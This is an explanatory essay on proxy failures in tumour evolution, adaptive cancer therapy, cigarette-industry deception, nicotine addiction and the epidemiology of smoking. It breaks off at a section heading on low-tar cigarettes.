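Immunologists call the interaction between a tumour and the immune system *immunoediting* and divide it into three phases. During *elimination*, immune cells destroy tumour cells, often before anyone could detect a tumour. If some tumour cells survive, an *equilibrium* may follow in which immune cells kill them about as fast as they divide. This can last for years, while new variants of the tumour cells keep appearing. *Escape* begins when some variants take over because the immune system can't recognise or kill them, and the tumour grows.

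For example, a tumour might have a million cells, ten of which no longer display the fragment that T cells recognise. If T cells kill 99.9% of the cells that do display it, about 1,000 of those remain, along with the ten hidden cells. The hidden cells have gone from 0.001% of the tumour to about 1%. Another attack of the same strength leaves about one recognisable cell and ten hidden ones, so the tumour is now tiny but T cells can't find most of it.

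T cells use the fragments on a cell's surface as a proxy for what is happening inside it, and they leave behind the tumour cells that pass this check. A cell can pass by no longer making the mutated protein, by losing the molecules that display fragments (as can happen with *HLA-A* and *B2M* mutations), or by making surface proteins that switch T cells off. Losing the display molecules is also risky for the tumour cell, because natural killer cells, another type of immune cell, attack cells that display too little.

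Mouse experiments support the idea that immune attack changes which tumour cells survive. In 2001 Robert Schreiber and colleagues reported that normal mice rejected many transplanted tumours that had grown in mice without working T cells. Tumours that had grown in normal mice usually survived when transplanted into other normal mice, presumably because the original host's immune system had already removed the most recognisable cells.

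### Peto's paradox

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that large, long-lived animals don't get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones, although they should if every cell has some chance of becoming cancerous. Compton, Vincze and colleagues repeat his example in *Paradoxical indeed* (2025). People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but their cancer risk isn't many orders of magnitude higher.

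Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, gives a simple version of the expected risk. If each of C cells has an independent chance p of becoming malignant over some period, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^C

With p at one in a million, the risk is 1% for an animal with 10,000 cells, 63% for one with a million and 95% for one with three million. A longer life should widen the gap. Lynch (2025) explains in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that the frequency of many cancers rises with about the sixth power of age, because several mutations have to accumulate. By that rule, living 30 times as long would multiply the risk by 729 million, even with no extra cells.

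The usual explanation is that large animals have evolved stronger defences, and elephants are the most famous example. A single set of human chromosomes has one *TP53* gene. *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans* reports that the elephant genome has 19 extra copies. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues exposed white blood cells to radiation, and about 15% of the elephant cells underwent apoptosis, compared with 7% of cells from healthy people. The figure was 3% for cells from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who inherit one faulty copy of *TP53* and often develop cancer young.

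These experiments show that elephant cells die more readily after damage, but they don't show that this is why elephants survive. Compton, Vincze and colleagues give published estimates of how many Asian elephants have malignant tumours that range from 0.4% to 14.6%, so it isn't even clear that elephants have unusually little cancer. In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023) exposed cells from 15 species to DNA damage. Species whose cells responded more strongly tended to have fewer tumours, but the trend was not statistically significant.

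There is also some evidence that large animals avoid mutations in the first place. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that the number of mutations in body cells varies only threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold. Among the nine species for which Compton, Harris and colleagues had mutation rates, those with higher rates had more tumours.

#### Is there a paradox?

Early comparisons of species found no relationship between size and cancer, but they covered few species and few animals from each. The final version of *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2025) used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species. Larger species had more tumours overall. Larger size was also linked to more malignant tumours, but only after the analysis adjusted for gestation time, because species with longer pregnancies had less cancer.

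In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species from the same records with a different statistical method. They found more malignant tumours in larger species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that the paradox is false.

Much of the argument that followed was about what the paradox is. Simons estimates that the cancer rate in Butler and colleagues' results rises from about 2.5% to about 7% over a roughly 3,000-fold increase in body mass, a tiny rise compared with the one in the simple formula. Butler and colleagues also argue that many birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as their body size changed, and they link this to a 56% reduction in the Asian elephant's predicted rate of malignancy. They have good evidence that size makes a difference, but the increase they found is still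 far too small to solve Peto's puzzle, which was about how much difference it makes.

The statistics also remain in dispute. In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) object that Butler and colleagues' model adds or subtracts a fixed number of tumours however many animals the vets examined. That may be overstated, since the model is a Poisson regression, which normally multiplies expected counts. Compton, Boddy and colleagues' reanalysis found no link between malignancy and past changes in body size, but it used transformed percentages, and Lynch considers a closely related method unsuitable for data with so many values near zero.

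Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several of the zoo datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, though both results were very uncertain. With fewer than 25 animals from a species, it is hard to distinguish a true cancer rate of 10% from zero. Researchers can therefore use the data to rule out an enormous effect of body size much more confidently than they can measure a small one.

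Within a species, cancer risk tends to rise with size, as the simple argument predicts. Taller people get more cancer, and larger dog breeds have higher cancer mortality. Breeders produced the largest dogs quickly, so stronger defences may not have had time to evolve. Compton, Vincze and colleagues suggest that lineages that shrink may have an advantage, because small animals could inherit defences that evolved in larger ancestors.

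### Why selection for defences fades with age

A defence spreads only if animals that have it leave more descendants. Aktipis writes that bodies suppress cheating cells just strongly and long enough to survive and function until reproductive age. Protection still helps after that age, because many animals keep breeding for years, but each additional year of protection tends to add fewer descendants.

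Suppose an animal starts breeding at two, has the same number of young each year and has a 10% annual chance of dying from something other than cancer. It can expect to have 43% of its young from age ten onwards but only 5% from age 30, because few animals live that long. If a cancer would otherwise kill every animal at ten, a defence that prevents it will spread even if it reduces fertility by 10%. If the cancer would kill them at 30, the same defence would leave them with fewer young overall, so selection would remove it.

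Defences against cancer use energy that could go to growth, reproduction or fighting infections, and p53 sometimes kills cells the body could have used. Howe and colleagues expect evolution to balance these drawbacks against how likely each kind of tumour is and how much harm it does. Cancers will therefore be most common where preventing them benefited past generations least.

Selection can continue after an animal stops breeding if the animal still helps its relatives. In the models in *Inclusive fitness effects can select for cancer suppression into old age*, selection favoured stronger defences against cancer in old age when parents or grandparents care for the young, or when groups raise them together. *Coevolution of cooperative lifestyles and reduced cancer prevalence in mammals* (2025) reports lower cancer rates in cooperative species. This fits the models, but they don't require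 cooperative species to have the lowest rates, because these species may also live longer, which gives cancer more time to develop.

Weak selection in old age explains why we can't expect the body's defences against cancer to last as long as we would like. A person of 75 may want to avoid cancer as much as a person of 25 does, but past selection has done much less to protect them. Weak selection doesn't explain every cancer, though. In the zoo records that Compton, Harris and colleagues studied, most animals that died with tumours died before reaching their species' average lifespan, with amphibians the main exception.

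### Adaptive therapy

Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose a patient can tolerate, and continue until the tumour starts growing again. This kills the cells that are sensitive to the drug and leaves any resistant ones with space and nutrients they previously had to compete for, an effect called *competitive release*. *Adaptive therapy*, intended for cancers that doctors don't expect to cure, pauses or reduces treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. It relies on resistance being a disadvantage when the drug is absent, so that sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones.

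Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe this competition with a standard equation from ecology. Leaving out a scaling factor, the growth rate per resistant cell is

r(1 − (R + αS)/K)

Here r is the maximum growth rate, R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, K is the number of cells the tumour can support, and α measures how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. With K = 10,000, R = 100, S = 8,000 and α = 1, resistant cells grow at 19% of their maximum rate. If a drug kills all the sensitive cells, the growth rate rises to 99% of the maximum. If α is 1.5 and the sensitive cells survive, the resistant population shrinks.

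The first trial began in 2015 at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. It enrolled men with prostate cancer that had spread and was growing even though treatment had cut their testosterone to very low levels. The men took abiraterone, which blocks the remaining testosterone production, including the tumour's own. Doctors tracked the tumour by measuring PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. They stopped abiraterone when PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

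*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reported early results from 11 men on adaptive dosing. It estimated a median time to progression of at least 27 months, compared with about 16.5 months under standard dosing. In *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021), Mistry objected that the report gave too little information about the patients, ignored known confounders and improperly compared the men with patients from earlier studies. He argued that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial shows that adaptive dosing is better.

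In *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang and colleagues accepted that their comparison groups were imperfect and that the trial might have selected men with a better outlook. They defended a second comparison, with 16 men at the same hospital who met the entry criteria but chose continuous treatment. Those men started with PSA levels and tumour grades similar to those of the trial participants.

By the 2022 report, the adaptive group had 17 men and the comparison group, on continuous treatment, had 16. Median time to progression was 33.5 months in the adaptive group and 14.3 months in the comparison group. Median survival was 58.5 months and 31.3 months, respectively. The men in the adaptive group spent an average of 46% of the trial off abiraterone. Seven of them were still alive, while everyone in the comparison group had died.

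The differences are large, but they come from 33 men who were not randomly assigned. Men who volunteer for an experimental schedule may be healthier or more closely monitored in ways that PSA and tumour grade don't capture, and the adaptive group did have more frequent PSA tests. The schedule also relies on PSA as a proxy, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that sensitive and resistant cells release similar amounts of it. If resistant cells released less, PSA could stay low while they multiplied, so the scans every 12 weeks are an important check.

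Earlier randomised trials had compared continuous and intermittent hormone treatment in men whose cancer still responded to it, and neither schedule was better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the eight months of continuous treatment that came first, which in their simulations nearly wiped out the sensitive cells. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, so it needs a separate test.

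Randomised trials of adaptive therapy are under way. One of them, ANZadapt, compares adaptive and continuous use of abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide, in advanced prostate cancer. Its planned size is 168 people, according to WhichTrial's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*, and its organiser, ANZUP, lists the trial as in follow-up.

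Another trial, ACTOv, tests the approach in ovarian cancer that has returned after treatment. It adjusts the dose of the chemotherapy drug carboplatin according to the level of CA125, a blood marker for the tumour, and compares this with standard dosing. Veeva's *Adaptive chemotherapy for ovarian cancer* lists 80 participants, and Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* gave 30 November 2026 as the end of recruitment. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (2025) reports that adapting the carboplatin dose to the tumour's response significantly prolonged survival in mice with ovarian cancer without raising the average daily dose. Resistant cells in that study were also less fit when the drug was absent, a disadvantage that adaptive therapy relies on.

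## How cigarette profits came apart from smokers' welfare

Markets select firms somewhat like tissues select cells. Profitable firms can grow, and firms that keep losing money close. Many economists defend this arrangement by arguing that profit is a good proxy for how much a firm benefits its customers.

Suppose a loaf of bread costs a baker $2 to make and is worth $5 to a customer. If the price is $3, the baker makes $1 and the customer gains $2. Neither would have agreed to a price that left them worse off. Bakers who face competition can't earn more just by raising prices, so they have to bake something people value more or bake more cheaply. On this account, profit draws money and labour to where they do customers the most good.

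John and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this with a probably invented story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, it made millions of flimsy, useless ones, and when they rewarded weight instead, it made a single enormous nail. The factory could not have done either if it had needed to find buyers.

Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, represents a proxy and its goal as two arrows and defines the information in the proxy as the cosine of the angle between them. If the angle between profit and well-being is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so a firm that cares only about profit still adds half a unit of well-being for each unit of profit. At 90 degrees it adds nothing, and at 120 degrees it destroys half a unit. Nobody can measure this angle for a real industry, but the picture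 explains why greed alone can't account for the harm cigarettes do, since a baker who cares only about money still feeds people.

Using profit as a measure of welfare relies on four assumptions about buyers: they know what the product will do to them, they can stop buying it, they alone bear any harm it does, and their preferences are stable. If each loaf did the customer $10 of harm that they didn't know about, every sale would leave them $8 worse off, and the baker would still make $1.

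Welfare here means how well smokers' lives go by their own lasting judgement. They may value other things above health, since people often accept risks for things they enjoy.

### Harm that sales did not register

A customer who gets stale bread can go to another baker the next day, but smokers get no such warning. According to *This is not a pipe*, an epidemic of lung cancer, once extremely rare, followed the spread of mass-produced cigarettes by about 25 years. *Tobacco and the Escalating Global Cancer Burden* (2011) relies on models in which deaths rise three to four decades after smoking does. Someone who smokes a pack a day for 30 years buys about 11,000 packs, and each purchase counts in the market as evidence of a satisfied customer.

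Smokers couldn't learn much from each other either while most were still in their first decades of smoking. The first suggestion of a link with lung cancer dates from 1912, but researchers gathered most of the proof in the 1930s and 1940s. By then cigarettes had sold well for a generation.

Some of the harm falls on people who never bought a cigarette. *Tobacco and the Escalating Global Cancer Burden* gives an estimate of 600,000 deaths from second-hand smoke, when projections put all deaths from tobacco at around six million a year. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. It doesn't reduce the price a smoker is willing to pay, so it doesn't reduce the company's profit.

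Most people who take up smoking are also too young for their choice to be good evidence of what they will want later. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* cites a court finding that most new smokers are under 18. A 15-year-old who starts smoking is choosing for their 50-year-old self, who will have different priorities and may by then have smoked for 35 years.

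### Nicotine and the brain's measure of value

The brain has to decide which actions deserve its limited time, energy and attention. John and colleagues describe dopamine, a chemical that neurons release, as one of the proxies it uses for value. When something turns out better than expected, dopamine neurons fire in a burst, which strengthens the connections that represent whatever led to that outcome. After many repetitions, the strength of those connections roughly tracks how rewarding an action has been on average, and the brain chooses actions with stronger connections more often.

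Nicotine attaches to receptors on the dopamine neurons and makes them release dopamine directly, so the brain registers a good result whether or not anything good has happened. In the terms used for the other cases, the components are the brain's representations of possible actions, and the overseeing system is the circuitry that chooses among them. Nicotine itself raises the score, which neither the representations nor the circuitry can manipulate.

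A small model shows why this is hard to unlearn. Let V be the brain's estimate of an action's value and r the reward it actually gets. After each repetition, V changes by

0.1 × (r − V)

If r is 1, V rises towards 1 and levels off, because the reward is no longer a surprise. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish modelled an addictive drug as a surge of dopamine, D, that expectation can't cancel, so V rises by at least 0.1 × D with each dose. If D is 0.5, each cigarette adds at least 0.05 to V, and each pack of 20 adds at least 1, the full value of the ordinary reward.

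The model can't be literally right, because real smokers' consumption levels off, and a 2007 experiment with rats and cocaine contradicted one of its predictions. But it shows how a learning system that works well for food can keep overvaluing a drug after thousands of repetitions, when experience should have corrected the error.

Repeated drug use also makes the dopamine system less sensitive. The user then needs more of the drug for the same effect, and other activities seem less worthwhile by comparison. John and colleagues add that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, so a smoker can badly want a cigarette that gives little pleasure. A sale shows only that somebody wanted the product enough to pay for it, so profits don't measure how much smokers enjoy cigarettes.

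Smokers still have some choice. John and colleagues, who think they are the first to describe addiction as a proxy failure, point out that most people restrain addictive impulses every day, and that experiences in childhood and adolescence affect who becomes addicted. They also worry that treating addiction purely as a brain disease draws attention away from its social and economic causes. Because nicotine is addictive, buying cigarettes is weaker evidence that a smoker benefits from them, but how much weaker varies from person to person.

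### What the companies did

The evidence that the companies did more than sell a product with an unlucky combination of properties comes mainly from a lawsuit. In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under a law against racketeering. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits, many of them the companies' own documents. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers.

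Philip Morris responded that the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But on appeal, the companies' lawyer told the court that the companies disagreed with the findings of fact but were not challenging any of them. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

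#### An agreement not to compete on health

In December 1953, as public concern about smoking grew, the presidents of five rival companies met to plan a joint response. They agreed that no manufacturer would seek an advantage by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's.

This agreement may have done more than any single false statement to separate the companies' profits from smokers' welfare. A company with a less harmful cigarette can normally win customers who are worried about cancer by advertising the difference, and its rivals then have to improve their own products or lose sales. The five companies still competed over brands and flavour but gave up competing in ways that would have informed smokers about the risks. The executive committee of their trade body, the Tobacco Institute, later insisted on a "united front" and warned that a company pursuing its own interest,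 particularly in advertising, would create "obvious vulnerability".

It is less clear that the agreement kept safer cigarettes off the market. Kessler concluded that the government had not proved that the companies chose not to use or sell feasible designs that might have been less hazardous.

#### Doubt as a product

On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and that they accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund objective research by scientists of unimpeachable integrity. Kessler found that by then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

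The claim that smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer was easier to defend in 1954 than later. Kessler writes that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964, but that there was no consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. At trial the companies argued that their pledges had not been false when they made them. But they said for more than 40 years that the question was open, and for most of that time they privately accepted that smoking caused disease.

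The promised research went partly to a committee that the companies set up in 1954 and later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) describes how John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, since funding sceptical scientists would keep a controversy going. Through the council and through accounts that lawyers controlled, the companies paid for projects that the lawyers expected to give favourable results, then cited the results as the work of disinterested researchers.

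An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the five companies, summed up the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly 20 years. In the passage, which SourceWatch reproduces from Kessler's opinion, he describes "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

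Doubt was enough to keep people smoking, even if the companies convinced no one that smoking was safe. Someone who finds it hard to quit looks for a reason to put it off, and an unsettled scientific question is a good one. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the purpose was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Each year of delay meant another 365 packs sold to a pack-a-day smoker. The companies valued this work enough to give the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million over its lifetime.

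The companies did the same for second-hand smoke, an issue they believed could decide whether the industry survived. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in a way that would hide their involvement, and its influential papers did not disclose the connection. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco paid for it and the Tobacco Institute's law firm ran it. The companies also formed an international committee, and British American Tobacco acknowledged internally that the committee's aim was "throwing up a smoke screen".

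#### Nicotine and new smokers

The companies studied how nicotine acts on the body and how a cigarette's physical and chemical design affects how much a smoker gets. Kessler found that they used this knowledge to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and for decades denied doing so. She also found that they misled smokers about "light" and low-tar brands.

Addicted customers still die or quit, so the companies needed new ones. Kessler wrote in the introduction to her opinion that they marketed to young people to ensure a supply of "replacement smokers", and that they denied this too (reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris*, 2006).

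The tobacco industry ran programmes, often with governments, that were supposed to discourage young people from smoking. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) reports that internal documents showed the programmes' real purpose was to fight regulation. Evaluations found that they either had no effect or increased smoking among the young. A government that counted such programmes as progress would also have been relying on a failed proxy.

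The companies therefore undermined all four assumptions that make profit a guide to welfare. They obscured the effects of smoking, made it harder to quit, disputed the harm to bystanders and recruited people too young to have settled preferences.

### Deaths and profits

*Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) puts tobacco-related deaths at more than 8 million a year worldwide. For the United States, *Harmful Marketing* (2025) gives an estimate of 480,000 deaths a year from cigarettes. According to the Justice Department, a statement that tobacco companies must display in American shops uses a slightly lower average of 1,200 deaths a day, or about 440,000 a year.

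The historian Robert Proctor estimated in 2012 that cigarette makers earn about $10,000 for each death their products cause. He assumed one death for every million cigarettes smoked and a profit of about one cent per cigarette. Figures for 2015 give a similar result. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the six largest manufacturers made more than $62 billion that year, and *Tobacco and the Escalating Global Cancer Burden* projected 6.4 million deaths from tobacco, which works out to about $9,700 per death.

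Both figures are rough. Other companies' products caused some of the deaths in 2015, and nearly all of the deaths came from tobacco sold decades earlier, when prices, profits and the number of smokers were different. Proctor's figure would double if companies earned two cents per cigarette, or halve if it took only 500,000 cigarettes to cause a death. It is also an average. A company doesn't gain $10,000 when a customer dies, and it loses that customer's future purchases.

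### Profiting from a failure in someone else's brain

Cigarette companies made money from smokers' addiction but lost customers when smokers died. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, in which one level of a system profits from a proxy's failure at another level.

| | In the smoker's brain | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The smoker's lasting welfare | Consumers' welfare |
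| Proxy | Dopamine signals | Profit |
| Components | Representations of possible actions | Cigarette companies |
| Overseeing system | Circuits that choose between actions | Buyers and investors |
| Failure | Nicotine raises the signal without a matching benefit | Addicted customers raise profit without a matching benefit |

Appropriation can be harmless. A dieter who chooses aspartame, for example, benefits from their own taste receptors' failure to distinguish it from sugar. Cigarette companies, however, profit from a product that harms smokers.

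One test for appropriation is whether repairing the lower-level failure would reduce the higher-level score. If smokers could enjoy cigarettes and still quit easily, many would quit, and profits would fall. The companies evidently expected this, since they designed cigarettes to sustain addiction. By contrast, a factory that pollutes a river would make just as much money if the fish survived the pollution, so its profit doesn't come from their deaths.

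By this test, lung cancer is like the dead fish. Cigarettes that were equally addictive but harmless would have been even more profitable, because customers would have lived longer. Profit didn't account for the disease, which is an ordinary flaw in a proxy, but it also rewarded the addiction that kept people at risk of the disease for decades.

Economists have long disputed whether advertising belongs in the same category. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1977 that advertising mainly informs people and doesn't change their tastes, so it helps consumers get what they already want. The opposing view is that it can create wants that serve the seller. Cigarette advertising fits the second view better. *Harmful Marketing* describes advertisements from the 1920s that linked smoking to weight loss for women, and later marketing that presented cigarettes as a path to social acceptance, especially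 for the young. It puts the industry's spending on advertising at $22.5 million a day. Very little of that marketing gave buyers the information they needed to decide whether smoking was worth it, and the companies had agreed not to compete on health, the most important consideration.

### Was smoking a rational choice?

If smokers weighed everything up correctly and still chose to smoke, they weren't making a mistake, and the companies weren't profiting from one. Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction allows for this. In their model, smoking today makes smoking more rewarding tomorrow and does lasting damage, and people take both effects into account before they start. They argue that an addict may be unhappy but would be unhappier without the drug.

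The theory makes testable predictions. A rational addict who expects cigarettes to become more expensive should cut down in advance, because a stronger habit will cost more to maintain. In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman examined cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985 and found patterns consistent with this prediction. A permanent price rise of 10% reduced smoking by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. Smokers clearly respond to prices and seem to look ahead to some extent, which is evidence that they are not helpless.

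But a smoker can look ahead and still act against their own plans. Suppose a cigarette gives pleasure worth 10 now and causes harm worth 15 much later, and that the smoker gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Today the smoker compares 10 with 7.5 and smokes. For tomorrow's cigarette, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the smoker compares 5 with 7.5 and plans to quit. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure is immediate again and the smoker smokes.

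Economists call this *present bias*. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed that present-biased smokers would also cut down before an expected price rise, so evidence that smokers look ahead fits both theories, even though the theories have very different implications for welfare. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers buy what they want on reflection. With present bias, the smoker buys a pack every day while sincerely intending to stop, and the company's profit depends only on the purchases.

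Kip Viscusi, another economist, questioned whether smokers were ignorant of the risks. In a 1985 survey, Americans estimated on average that 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. Smokers' average estimate was 37. Viscusi thought the true figure was between 5 and 10. If he was right, the campaign of doubt had failed by the 1980s, at least on this question, and better information might have encouraged people to smoke.

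The survey has less bearing on people who started earlier. It took place 21 years after the Surgeon General's report, by which time someone who started in 1950 had smoked for 35 years. It also asked people about 100 smokers in general rather than about themselves, and people can believe that smoking is dangerous while expecting to quit before it harms them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that young smokers think this way because they underestimate how hard quitting will be. In a survey he reported, more than 85% of adult smokers said they wouldn't start again if they had the choice.

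Viscusi's later work makes the rational account harder to believe. In 2008 he and Joni Hersch used the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs to estimate the cost to smokers of their own increased risk of death. For men, the cost was $222 a pack at a discount rate of 3% a year. A rational man who knew this would smoke only if he got more than $222 worth of enjoyment from every pack. The figure drops below $25 if smokers discount the future by 15% a year or more, but someone that impatient is close to the present-biased smoker who regrets the habit later.

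Some smokers probably do fit Becker and Murphy's description. For them, the companies' profits reflected a real benefit, which is a good reason not to treat every cigarette sold as a loss to the smoker. But the regret that so many others express suggests that these smokers are a minority.

### Did the companies drift, or did the market?

A cigarette company's purpose was to make money for its shareholders, and it did that very well. On this view, protecting health was never its job, so it can't have drifted from that goal. If anything drifted, it was the relationship between profit and welfare that the market relied on.

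That seems mostly right, and it is a difference from cancer. Some tumour cells become able to thrive without growth signals, whereas cigarette companies always depended on profit, and one that stopped making money would have closed like any other company. Replacing a company's managers with more scrupulous people might not have helped for long. In Braganza's computer model of competition on a proxy, competitors with low scores drop out and are replaced by copies of the winners. The model settles at a level of corruption that depends on how much information the proxy carries and how strongly people want to serve the real goal. The model isn't evidence about tobacco in particular, but it explains how an industry could keep behaving badly through several generations of executives.

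The bad arrangement shaped the companies, but they also worked to keep it bad. Their customers were supposed to be the check on them, and the companies spent decades weakening that check. Unlike a baker with stale bread, they paid for research to stop customers noticing what was wrong with the product. They were more like the manager in John Wentworth's example, who replaces the measure that exposed his poor results.

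Even Milton Friedman, who argued that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, required it to compete "without deception or fraud". The defence that the companies were never meant to serve health is also hard to reconcile with the Frank Statement, in which they told the country that health came before everything else in their business.

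## How smoking was brought down and how the industry responded

Smokers could not learn the risk of lung cancer from their own experience, so researchers had to find it by comparing large groups of people. They had strong evidence by 1950, but smoking in the United States didn't begin its long decline until the mid-1960s. The first attempt at a remedy, the low-tar cigarette, did little or nothing for smokers' health.

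### Finding the cause

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors put this down to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust or the dust from tarred roads. Two German studies had linked the disease to smoking in 1939 and 1943, but according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-language research rarely cited them until much later. *Medicine and the Public* reports that the British researcher Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes after studying death certificates, but few people then accepted a statistical correlation as an explanation of disease.

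*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) used a *case-control* design, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Hospital social workers interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also interviewed a patient of the same sex and about the same age who didn't have cancer. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of having smoked were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer (647/2 divided by 622/27).

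That figure depends heavily on two men, so the amounts people smoked are better evidence. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others. Doll and Hill roughly estimated that the risk rose in proportion to the amount smoked.

An interviewer who knew a patient had lung cancer might have pressed harder for a history of smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 of the patients had lung cancer. These patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease.

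Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results from the United States in the same year. As Doll and Hill summarise them, 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients of similar ages. About 51% of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the others.

Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. They could not think of anything else that would lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease decades later. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who became a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, later argued that genes might. He also emphasized the 1950 study's odd finding that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't.

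In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much Fisher's explanation would require. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a fraction s of smokers and a fraction n of non-smokers carry the gene, smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is

(1 + s(k − 1)) / (1 + n(k − 1))

If the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio is less than s/n, however large k is. So to explain a tenfold difference in risk, the gene would have to be more than ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found a gene that came close to this. A gene carried by more than a tenth of non-smokers couldn't explain the difference even if every smoker carried it.

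A *cohort* study avoids some of the weaknesses of a case-control study because it records people's habits first, then tracks who becomes ill. Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors in 1951 to ask about their smoking. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* puts the cohort at 40,701 doctors, whom researchers followed for 50 years. The first results, in Doll and Hill's *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (1954), also linked smoking to lung cancer. The 50-year results, which Doll and colleagues published in 2004, showed that lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than people who never smoked. Quitting at 50 regained about six of those years, and quitting at 30 regained nearly all of them.

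When the US Surgeon General's advisory committee reported on smoking in 1964, it could draw on many such studies. It reported that across seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. Those studies compared workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and they didn't record who smoked. The Surgeon General had let the tobacco companies veto candidates for the committee, which made it harder for them to call the result biased.

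### The low-tar cigarette

Researchers had produced cancers in mice by painting tobacco tar on their backs, so health officials reasoned that cigarettes with less tar would cause less cancer. This mattered because most smokers were unable or unwilling to quit. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, told manufacturers they could state tar and nicotine figures if these came from a standard machine test.

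The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s. The FTC knew that people didn't smoke like this, but it wanted a uniform way to compare brands (FTC notice, Federal Register, 2008).

The machine-measured tar yield of the average American cigarette, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* (2001). Smokers' actual intake did not fall correspondingly.

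#### How the readings fell

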